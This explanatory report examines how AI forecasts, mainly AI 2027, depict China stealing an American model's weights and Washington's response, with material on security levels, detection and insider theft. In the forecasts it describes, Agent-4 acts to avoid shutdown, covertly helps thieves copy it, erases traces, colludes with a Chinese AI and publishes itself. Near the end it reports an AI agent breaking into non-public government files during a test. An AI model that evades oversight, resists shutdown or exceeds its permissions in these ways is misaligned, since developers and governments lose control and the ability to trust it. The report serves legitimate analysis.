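# Stolen AI Model Weights as the Trigger for American Escalation in AI Scenarios

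## What model weights are and why their theft matters to forecasters

In several detailed forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence, a rival state, nearly always China, steals a leading American AI model by copying the file that makes it up. Washington responds by tightening security at the company that built the model, drawing that company closer to the military, retaliating, and pushing its own AI effort harder. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), one widely read example, sets the theft in February 2027, when the fictional Chinese leader, DeepCent, is behind its fictional American rival, OpenBrain.

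An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers little by little, over huge quantities of text, to improve the model's predictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, uses "weights" for all the parameters that a model learns in training, and "frontier model" for one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day.

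A leading model's weights make a large file because there can be trillions of them. Each weight typically takes up one or two bytes of storage, so a trillion of them fill one or two terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). RAND cites an estimate that puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in the terabytes. The model that China steals in *AI 2027* takes up about three terabytes. A few ordinary hard drives would hold it, but producing such a file is very expensive, with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

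Most stolen technology takes a lot of work to use. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, gives the example of the lithography machines that print advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and harder still to keep running. Stolen model weights take much less work. A copy is identical to the original, so it performs exactly as well, and the thief can also retrain it for new purposes and remove any limits the developer put on its use. The developer cannot get the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two candidates were models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

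The thief still needs chips. RAND names two requirements for using stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. An attacker may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Computing power is cheap for a single conversation (RAND estimated under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process) but very expensive at the scale forecasters care about. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain fills three huge data centres with copies of one model to write training data for the next. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in that story, has to scramble to run the same model efficiently after stealing it. A rival without many chips would get little work out of a stolen model, even though it would be as good as the victim's.

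Forecasters care about that work because some of it is AI research. They track the research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's research on better training methods goes with the help of its own AI than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work produces what would otherwise take a week and a half. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's first research model a multiplier of 1.5 and its successor, which China steals, a multiplier of 3. Whoever steals such a model can also build the next one faster. Without the assumption that AI speeds up research, the theft would be an expensive case of industrial espionage, of a kind Washington has lived with for decades.

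### Weights, secrets and answers

A rival can also try to steal the methods that produced the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, defines these as the new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Forecasters usually call them algorithmic secrets. They include ways to structure a model, clean its training data, improve it after the main training run, and run it efficiently. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

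Secrets are also much smaller than weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, compares a kilobyte a month of valuable secrets with two terabytes of weights. He puts the difference at about a million times, though his own figures give about two billion. He estimates that around a thousand employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. Experts at a RAND workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

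Whether stolen weights or stolen training methods are worth more depends on the thief. Weights give immediate use of one model. A training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge some secrets to be, in certain respects, more valuable than any single model. This is less true in the world of *AI 2027*, where the model does research itself, so a thief with the weights can use it to discover new methods. That largely explains why the story's Chinese leadership still wants the weights, even though its spies already collect OpenBrain's methods.

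The third route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another without taking its weights or the secrets behind it. A rival can send many questions to an American model through the service that any customer uses, then train its own model to imitate the replies. The copy picks up some of the original's ability. Lohn treats this separately from hacking because the model is only answering questions as it normally does, and he is unsure whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbids it. Distillation works only on a model that the rival can question, and OpenBrain keeps its best model for internal use.

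People do not always keep to these distinctions. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal weights, and its study covers mimicry of the weights as well as theft and copying. Lohn discusses an April 2026 Senate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, under the heading of distillation. An American official who refers to a stolen model may mean a copied file or a few million recorded answers.

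### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight theft nearly always use RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, and RAND sorted attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation.

| Level | Attacker that the level should stop | Budget | Team | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | up to $1,000 | 1 person | several days |
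| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 | 1 person | several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | up to $1 million | 10 people | several months |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | up to $10 million | 100 people | a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | up to $1 billion | 1,000 people | several years |

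The figures are rough equivalents. Insiders are placed at SL3 with much less money than a criminal syndicate because they already have access that the syndicate would have to gain. The budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5. The strongest states can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year and reserve the SL5 type for a handful of targets. RAND also describes higher levels more cautiously, writing that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

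Dean made the scale more exact for *AI 2027*. In his version, a company reaches a given level for weights if it would have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing them in under two months. He scores secrets separately, by whether an attacker can get one of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. A company can therefore be fairly safe against one kind of theft and highly vulnerable to the other.

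Both versions measure whether a theft fails, but neither gives the chance that the victim of a successful theft would find out. RAND does recommend monitoring. A company at SL2 logs sensitive access to the weights, and one at SL3 adds automatic alerts for odd behaviour and decoys to lure intruders. RAND also expects the file's size to make copying easier to monitor. But it notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company at SL3 that loses its weights to a top-priority state operation might learn of it within the hour or not at all, and its security level is not enough to tell which is more likely.

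### What a scenario claims

A scenario is a forecast written as a dated story about one possible course of events. Governments have long used scenarios for planning. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties about AI in different ways to produce five contrasting futures, and warns that the real future will contain elements of each. Officials can test a policy against all five without believing that any one of them will happen.

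A probability forecast attaches odds to an event with a date, such as a 30% chance that some state steals a frontier model before 2030. Over many such forecasts, anyone can check whether the odds were right. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) contrast scenario planners, who think there are too many possible futures to do more than judge which are plausible, with forecasters, who think the odds can be worked out.

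*AI 2027* falls between the two. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, told Jasmine Sun in an interview that the story was his best guess at what would happen and was not meant to entertain or prove a point. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls it a descriptive forecast. The *AI 2027* team asked security professionals at workshops whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean reports a strong consensus that one would, and takes this as a sign that current security is far from stopping states. The scenario describes a theft in February 2027 that an alarm reveals the same morning and that leads to cyberattacks on DeepCent, which is only one of many thefts that would fit that broader forecast.

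*AI 2027* has human-level AI arrive in 2027 because that was its forecasters' modal year, the one they considered most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of its arrival, were somewhat later because they allowed for a long tail of slow outcomes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 before publication, and the team kept the earlier date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

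Two further cautions apply to any single scenario. First, some of its turns depend on chance and others on things the writer does not know, and a reader cannot always tell which is which. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, draws this distinction and gives as one "crossroads" China's decision about when to steal, assuming that theft would work only once. Whether a particular operation succeeds is partly luck. Uncertainty about how an American president would react comes mostly from ignorance, so any probability assigned to it describes the forecaster's knowledge more than the world. Second, Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who work from one scenario are more prone to anchoring, in which later estimates are all based on a first one that nobody rechecks. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose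 combining scenarios with probability forecasts, so that a plausible story comes with a judgment of how likely it is.

### The five links

The stolen-weights plot suits that treatment because it has five links that one can judge separately. The first is the theft. The second is detection, when the victim discovers that someone has copied the weights. The third is attribution, when investigators and then a government decide who did it, and may or may not say so in public. The fourth is the American response, and the fifth is the effect on the race between the two countries.

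Some answers need fewer links than others. A company can tighten its security as soon as it knows of a theft, whoever the thief was, but a government that wants to hit back needs a culprit. For retaliation, the odds multiply:

P(retaliation) = P(theft) × P(detection, given a theft) × P(attribution, given detection) × P(retaliation, given attribution)

As an illustration, if each of the four steps were 80% likely, the chance of all four happening would be about 41%. The full story would be more likely wrong than right, even though each step is probable. If detection were only 40% likely and the other three steps stayed at 80%, the chance would fall to about 20%. The theft can affect the race even if it goes undetected, because the thief still gains from the weights.

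*AI 2027* contains an example of a chain that stops at the second link. By the time of the weight theft, Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years, keeping up with its algorithmic secrets and sometimes taking code, which is much harder to detect than the removal of a multi-terabyte file. The story mentions no American response to this spying. The United States responds only after a monitoring program flags an unusual transfer and the company's leaders call the White House. Had the program missed the transfer, DeepCent would have had the same three terabytes, the same chips to run them on and the same gain in research speed, but the President would not have known of a theft to retaliate for.

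## How the scenarios tell the theft

The theft takes up only a few paragraphs of *AI 2027*, but the story builds up to it for a year. By early 2026 OpenBrain is using Agent-1, its first research model, to speed up its own work, and its executives realise that a thief could do the same. A year earlier, the worst risk was a leak of training methods. Now, if China stole Agent-1, it could speed up its research by nearly 50%. OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees and security typical of a fast-growing technology firm, which is SL2 on RAND's scale. It is working towards SL3 and is a long way from being able to protect itself against states.

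### Beijing waits for a better model

After years of favouring factories over software companies, China's General Secretary commits the state to AI in mid-2026. Chinese companies begin to share their research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds DeepCent a very large data centre in a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips there. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain at this point. Some party officials want to disrupt the West's chip supply by blockading or even invading Taiwan.

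DeepCent's weaker models also give its researchers less help, and more chips do not solve that problem. The Chinese intelligence agencies therefore put more effort into a plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. By now OpenBrain has reached SL3 and keeps the weights on a well-protected server. The agencies think they can steal them with the help of their spies, but "perhaps only once", since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's defences will have become too strong.

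The research multipliers in the story show why Beijing might wait for Agent-2 instead of stealing Agent-1. Agent-1, with a multiplier of 1.5, adds half a week of research to every week of work. Agent-2, with a multiplier of 3, adds two weeks, so a week with it is worth about four times as much to a thief. If Beijing has only one attempt, waiting is the better choice as long as the later attempt is at least about a quarter as likely to succeed. This leaves out the months in which DeepCent could already have been using Agent-1, which would favour going early. In mid-2026 Beijing would have had to guess at all of this, because Agent-2 did not exist yet.

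Beijing faces a dilemma only because it believes OpenBrain would notice a theft. If the company missed the loss of Agent-1, the same spies could come back for Agent-2, and Beijing would have no reason to hold off. Beijing therefore steals once instead of perhaps repeatedly, and waits until February 2027, the month OpenBrain tells the White House what Agent-2 can do. A theft of Agent-1 in 2026 would have come when OpenBrain's work mattered much less to the President.

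### The briefing and the alarm

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has ties to the American military before the theft. In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly starts to hire the company for cyber work, data analysis and research. According to a note, the contract is public and has a high-priority rating. Military bureaucracy slows the work.

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2. Its safety team finds that if the model escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid discovery. The company decides not to release it, partly for that reason but mostly to keep it for its own research. About 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 in government know what Agent-2 can do. Several of them are spies, many of them unwilling, such as people whose families still live in China and who are vulnerable to threats.

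Alarm about Chinese spying on AI laboratories predated *AI 2027*. The scenario links to a chapter on locking down the laboratories in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He urged American companies to protect their weights and training methods from foreign states. Aschenbrenner was arguing for a policy, while *AI 2027* had to specify which model China would steal, in which month, and how the President would respond.

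In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body for AI. It does this out of self-interest, because it thinks only the executive branch can stop it, Congress and the courts being too slow, and it expects officials to find out about Agent-2 anyway. The officials are most interested in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is happening at the time.

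Someone at the White House suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and other cabinet officials think it is too early. A memo gives the President options from doing nothing to a full takeover. He listens to his advisers from the technology industry, who warn that a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and settles for adding security requirements to the company's military contract.

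In AI 2027, Chinese operatives copy Agent-2 out of OpenBrain's data centre in under two hours, with help from an insider who has legitimate access. A copy of Agent-1 raises the alarm, although in a technical note to the scenario the thieves fool live monitoring or switch it off.

AI 2027 covers attribution in one sentence, which calls the signs of a state operation "unmistakable", and the next American move is against DeepCent. Nobody in the story investigates, disagrees about the evidence or asks Beijing for an explanation. Russia is also trying to steal the model, and fails only because it started late and had not placed its spies well. Those signs would fit Russia as well as China, so the President must have had some further reason to pick China, which the story does not include.

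### What the President does

The White House gives OpenBrain less freedom and puts military and intelligence staff on its security team, whose first job is to prevent another theft. OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres. Closing all of them would be simplest, but data centres that are training a model together have to exchange its weights quickly, and a complete closure would delay the work too much. OpenBrain monitors the remaining connections more closely and adds another layer of encryption.

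The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By now 40% of China's AI computing power is in the Tianwan zone, which has no outside network connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both governments then move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious. DeepCent's weaker chips do not work well together, but Agent-2 is good at fixing this, and within about a month the Chinese project uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

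The President responds within a few weeks and, apart from the troop movements, in secret. There are no public accusations, sanctions or criminal charges at this stage, and he does not reopen the question of nationalisation.

By May the officials consider the weights safe. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, is a much larger file, about ten terabytes, and the company has closed enough fast connections that copying it out would take more than three months. The officials still worry about training methods, because employees can pass them on in conversation. The military contract now requires security clearances within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their access, the last group because they might go to the press. One spy, who is not Chinese, escapes these measures and keeps sending methods to Beijing until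 August, when the government starts wiretapping employees.

August also brings the most drastic plans in the story. The White House tightens controls on chip exports and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. It also prepares to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry. Officials take these steps because they have realised how fast AI research is moving, with OpenBrain's multiplier now at 25, and are planning for the loss of their lead. The theft does not prompt these steps, but it does lead directly to the new security staff, the failed cyberattacks and the movements around Taiwan.

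The theft has a longer effect through the gap between the two countries. DeepCent is only two months behind in August, and that figure comes up again in October, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, which researchers suspect is working against them. Those who want to continue argue that a pause would give up America's lead. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. DeepCent slips to three months behind, and the General Secretary offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. The two countries then rapidly build up arms on the advice of their own AIs until they reach a deal in 2029.

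### Why only one model

China never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4, though both are far more useful than Agent-2. In August 2027, some Chinese officials suggest another theft, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, but nothing comes of it. They expect to have to train their own models from then on.

In an online discussion after publication, a reader asked Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, whether it was naive to think that China could take the weights only once or twice, especially if it could also distil the models. One of the scenario's writers replied that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible, and that whether to include one had been a toss-up during writing.

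The writer remembered two main reasons for including only one theft. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make a second theft much harder and, above all, much slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it less than the first and cost it more. The team had also assumed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Chinese and American sabotage of each other's projects would roughly cancel out. The writer thought the story might change a good deal if attackers had the advantage.

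A reviewer who commented on the draft disagreed with the outcome. The reviewer guessed that China would have stolen at least the later stages of training, from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. The reviewer thought a single theft was plausible but less likely. The disagreement was about upload limits, which cap how much data can leave a data centre and protect Agent-3 because it is so large. If removing ten terabytes takes three months, removing one takes nine days. The reviewer had become less confident in the limits because developers were moving towards smaller models with more training after the main run, and because there might be better ways to compress a model than the team had assumed.

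The reviewer also gave a reason not to give the disagreement much weight. OpenBrain has only three main models before December 2027, when its security is forecast to reach SL5. Two thefts would already take two of the three, and an operation that needs months of preparation can happen only a few times in a story that moves this fast.

Nobody in the exchange argued that a single theft was clearly the most likely course. Including only one matters to the plot because the President would face a second theft having already used his first responses. He would already have his own people on OpenBrain's security team, and he would know that cyberattacks on the Tianwan zone did not work. He would have to accept the loss or respond more harshly, and *AI 2027* does not indicate which he would choose.

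### A theft that nobody notices

Members of the same team have since worked on a scenario in which China does steal twice, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). One main change from *AI 2027* is that OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. The other is that Agent-4 can fight back. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 is hostile to its makers and shuts it down without trouble.

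The theft of Agent-2 happens much as before. DeepCent is more than six months behind, China has spies in all three American companies, and DeepCent's hackers take the weights between January and April 2027. The theft is "not subtle". DeepCent retrains the model to release it as Deep-1. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three companies and adds security requirements to their contracts. The companies comply and keep racing one another. This time the President orders no cyberattacks on DeepCent, and no forces move around Taiwan. This milder response suggests that the theft did not make the retaliation in *AI 2027* inevitable.

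By September Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work. It has its own goals and expects the company to discover them and shut it down. It could copy itself out, but it would then have little computing power, no powerful allies and no excuse if anyone caught it. Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, so Agent-4 lets the next one succeed. In early October Chinese hackers take a full copy without knowing that they had help. Agent-4 removes the traces, and OpenBrain does not find out. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 also handles the company's security and is supposed to keep the Chinese out.

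DeepCent hands the stolen model to Deep-1 to study. The two AIs secretly agree to work together, and China's models improve so quickly that by early November China is ahead for the first time. American intelligence can see that DeepCent's best model is far better than the one it had less than two months earlier, but does not know why. The President responds anyway, using the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris Labs, which he considers safer. He also sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to make decisions that affect national security.

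This step is tougher than anything Washington did about the theft it knew of. The step was a response to a rival's sudden progress, which intelligence agencies can see without learning where it came from. An undetected theft can therefore still lead to escalation.

The largest American response in the scenario comes later in November and has little to do with China's theft. Agent-4 publishes its own weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments. Washington threatens to restrict trade with any country that runs the model and to expel its diplomats. It also offers 15% of America's AI computing power to countries that accept American inspectors in their large data centres. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, India and Brazil. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. By the end of the year the United States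 and China have signed a treaty that shuts down most of the world's AI computing power for several months.

In comments he added to the scenario, Kokotajlo called this sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things often happened in the crisis exercises his team runs. He had not previously thought carefully about what would happen if China stole a hostile model and gave it to its own AI.

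Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, were closely involved in the choices made in the later story, which deliberately keeps the 2027 dates, OpenBrain, DeepCent and the theft of Agent-2 so that readers can see the effect of the changes. The two stories are therefore not independent forecasts, and their agreement on the Agent-2 theft adds almost nothing to the case that such a theft is likely. Their differences are more informative because they show which parts of the plot the team was willing to change.

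### Scenarios without a stolen file

Anthropic, which develops the frontier Claude models, left weight theft out of its scenarios altogether. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible states of the competition between the United States and China in 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. The paper aims to persuade American policymakers, so each scenario shows the result of a policy rather than a sequence of events.

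In the first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, makes distillation harder and promotes American AI at home and abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so when an American laboratory makes a breakthrough in 2028, China doesn't have something similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

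In this account, Chinese laboratories keep up by smuggling chips, using American chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic calls the distillation "systematic industrial espionage", a phrase another writer might use for the theft of weights. But nobody steals weights here, and there is no single moment when somebody discovers a loss. Anthropic presents the evasion of chip controls as an open secret, and reports that AI experts in China openly discuss how much their companies depend on distillation.

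With no moment of discovery, there is no crisis in Anthropic's account, and the American measures are ordinary: bigger enforcement budgets, a law clarifying that this kind of distillation is illegal, and more information sharing between companies and the government. Nobody launches cyberattacks or moves ships. In *AI 2027* the policy is a response to the theft, whereas in Anthropic's account policy set beforehand determines how much China can take.

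The paper's omission of weight theft is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks it unlikely. The company wanted specific measures from Congress and the administration, and tighter chip controls and action against distillation would both help its business. It also had less reason than an outside forecaster to dwell on the possible theft of its own models. Still, the paper shows that a scenario can reach a close and dangerous race in 2028 without a theft.

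*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sorts five scenarios by whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or levels off, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. Theft is not one of the basic variables, but the first variable affects what stolen weights are worth and the second affects how many targets a thief has. The Centre also discusses open-weight models, which a rival has no need to steal because their developers publish them for anyone to download.

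### The thefts side by side

For each case, the table lists who takes what, how the victim finds out, how soon someone is blamed, what Washington does and what follows. It includes Anthropic's two scenarios for comparison, although nobody steals weights in them.

| Scenario | Who takes what | How the victim finds out | How soon the blame comes | What Washington does | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
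| *AI 2027*, for years until August 2027 | Chinese spies take OpenBrain's training methods and some code | Slowly; wiretaps expose the last spy | No public accusation | Security clearances, then wiretaps | China keeps up with American methods until it loses its last spy |
| *AI 2027*, February 2027 | China copies Agent-2 | An AI monitor reports an odd transfer that morning | At once, with no investigation | New security staff, cyberattacks on DeepCent, forces moved around Taiwan | DeepCent is two months behind in August |
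| AI Futures Project, January to April 2027 | China copies Agent-2 | The theft is too obvious to miss | Soon, with no investigation | New security staff and contract terms at three companies | DeepCent turns Agent-2 into Deep-1 |
| AI Futures Project, October 2027 | China copies Agent-4, which lets the thieves in | Washington still does not know in November | Never | Moves computing power to Elaris Labs after seeing DeepCent's progress | China takes the lead in November |
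| Anthropic, first scenario | Chinese laboratories seek chips and distil American models | Everyone already knows | Already public | Tightens chip controls and acts against distillation | American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 |
| Anthropic, second scenario | Chinese laboratories do the same, with more success | Everyone already knows | Already public | Leaves the gaps open or loosens controls | Chinese models a few months behind in 2028 |

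## Would the theft be noticed?

### The morning alarm

In *AI 2027*, a copy of Agent-1 raises the alarm early on the morning that thieves steal Agent-2, although according to the technical note they have fooled the live monitoring or switched it off. In the security supplement, Dean expects the US government to find out "within a month".

These statements are compatible if Agent-1 missed the transfer as it happened and found it a few hours later in the stored records, since live monitoring means the checks that run while the data is moving. The active part of the theft takes under two hours, so a theft in the middle of the night and an alarm at dawn would leave time for that. If the thieves switched the monitoring off, they also left a gap in the records, which is another reason to look. An alarm the same morning would be well within Dean's month.

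But Dean would probably not have written "within a month" if same-day discovery had seemed likely. The story shows the fast end of what Dean expected, and this matters to the plot. If the theft had been discovered four weeks later, the President would have been responding to a rival that already had Agent-2 running well on its weaker chips.

### Why a company might notice quickly

The best argument that the theft would be noticed early is the size of the file. Much of the data leaving a company that sells access to AI is text. If a typical reply takes up three kilobytes, a three-terabyte model is as large as a billion replies. A transfer that big to an unfamiliar address would stand out in the next day's traffic figures even if nobody was watching at the time.

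An AI company can also use its own models to monitor its network. Human analysts can read only a sample of a large network's records, but OpenBrain could have thousands of copies of Agent-1 read all of them. False alarms would be a problem, though. Suppose a data centre makes 100,000 large transfers a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. The security team would get ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, against perhaps one real theft. Someone would have to check each alarm before anyone told the President. *AI 2027* describes no checking between the alarm and the report to the White House, which suggests that either the monitor is far more accurate than this or the theft is very crude.

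The technical note describes the theft in the story as fast but not covert, and Beijing has reasons to prefer speed. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so a copy that took two months to collect would be well out of date. A long operation would also give the company more chances to find the spies or close the route. A thief may therefore accept being discovered in order to finish quickly, as Beijing does here.

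American agents inside DeepCent could report the theft even if every monitor failed. Dean forecasts what share of the employees with access to each side's main secrets are leaking them to the other. For DeepCent the share peaks at 1%, and the last American source loses access in May 2027. On a team of several hundred, 1% is a handful of people, and some would still be in place in February. DeepCent could hardly test and retrain a stolen model without many of its researchers realising what it was. The percentages are guesses, though. Dean's starting figure of 0.5% for American companies is roughly the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He lowers it slightly for China based on a poll of security professionals.

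If Dean's dates are right, Washington would have no such source by October 2027. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Chinese hackers steal Agent-4 that month and nobody in America finds out.

### Why a company might miss it

Copying Agent-2's weights would leave the originals in place, so OpenBrain's researchers would go on using the model with no fault or delay to make them suspicious. The company would have to notice the copying itself, which can look like ordinary work. Data centres that train a model together exchange its weights, and staff load new versions onto the machines that run it. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company could handle model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. The theft in *AI 2027* depends on one such insider's legitimate access, and a system built to detect outsiders might well fail to flag that person.

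A thief with no deadline can also spread the copying over a long period so that no single day looks unusual. Dean's security levels cover attempts that take under two months, so a company could meet his standard and still be vulnerable to a slower theft, unless its upload limits made the copying too slow to be useful.

A faster theft is therefore harder to hide, so how soon the victim finds out depends largely on whether the thief cares more about speed or secrecy. A government in less of a hurry than Beijing, or one that also wanted to steal the next model, would have good reason to choose secrecy.

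### How long real intruders stay hidden

The usual measure of how quickly victims find intruders is dwell time, the time between entry and discovery. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that organisations call in after a break-in, publishes new figures every year. Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so start out with an employee's access.

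Criminals bring the overall median down because many of them work fast, and those who want a ransom have to announce themselves. Mandiant (2026) says the median rose to 14 days because a group of intruders stays hidden for longer, often in network-edge devices that security software does not cover. One of their tools, malware called BRICKSTORM, has remained in networks for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so a company that finds such an intruder may never learn how the person got in or what happened in the first ten months, including whether anyone copied the weights.

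In 52% of Mandiant's cases the victim found the first evidence itself, and in the rest the first sign came from outside. For an AI company, that outside source might well be the FBI or an intelligence agency. The US government would then know before the company did, whereas in *AI 2027* the company knows first.

Dwell time is an imperfect guide to the scenario because it is measured from the intruder's entry, which may come long before the theft. By February 2027, Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years. If investigators traced the operation back to its beginning, the dwell time would be several years, even though the alarm came the same morning as the theft. Similarly, a company that finds an intruder after 122 days may have had its important files copied only the day before.

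The Salt Typhoon intrusions show how long a state can stay inside large companies with professional security staff. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to China. In autumn 2024 the press reported that the group had broken into American telephone carriers, and by the end of December the White House had counted nine of them. The hackers reached the call records of a large number of people, mostly around Washington. American and allied agencies later dated the group's activity to at least 2021, and Cisco's security researchers described one case in which it kept access for more than three years. Carriers are softer targets than a data centre that guards one valuable file, because they run a lot of old equipment from many makers. Still, the hackers collected data for a long time from companies that Washington already considered critical.

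### An engineer with access

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. While he was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was in the office, according to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

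According to the indictment prosecutors filed against Ding in March 2024, Google discovered the uploads at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after the first one. Google had learned that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing, and it then searched his network history, which had contained the evidence all along.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. In October, almost four and a half years after the first upload, Washington imposed sanctions on five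 Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He was still appealing at the time (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In *AI 2027*, retaliation comes within a few weeks of the theft.

Ding's documents would have filled a tiny fraction of three terabytes, so his case is poor evidence about whether a monitor would catch a very large transfer. It is better evidence about insider theft, because a Google employee copied secrets into Google's own cloud service for a year even though the company employs some of the world's best security engineers. It seems entirely possible that the theft of algorithmic secrets, which *AI 2027* already treats as much harder to detect, would go unnoticed for a year or two.

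### A break-in that nobody saw for eight weeks

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test of its abilities. The company discovered the break-in 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

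According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it about a day and a half later. They did not confirm that the weakness was real until 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email and three months after the break-in.

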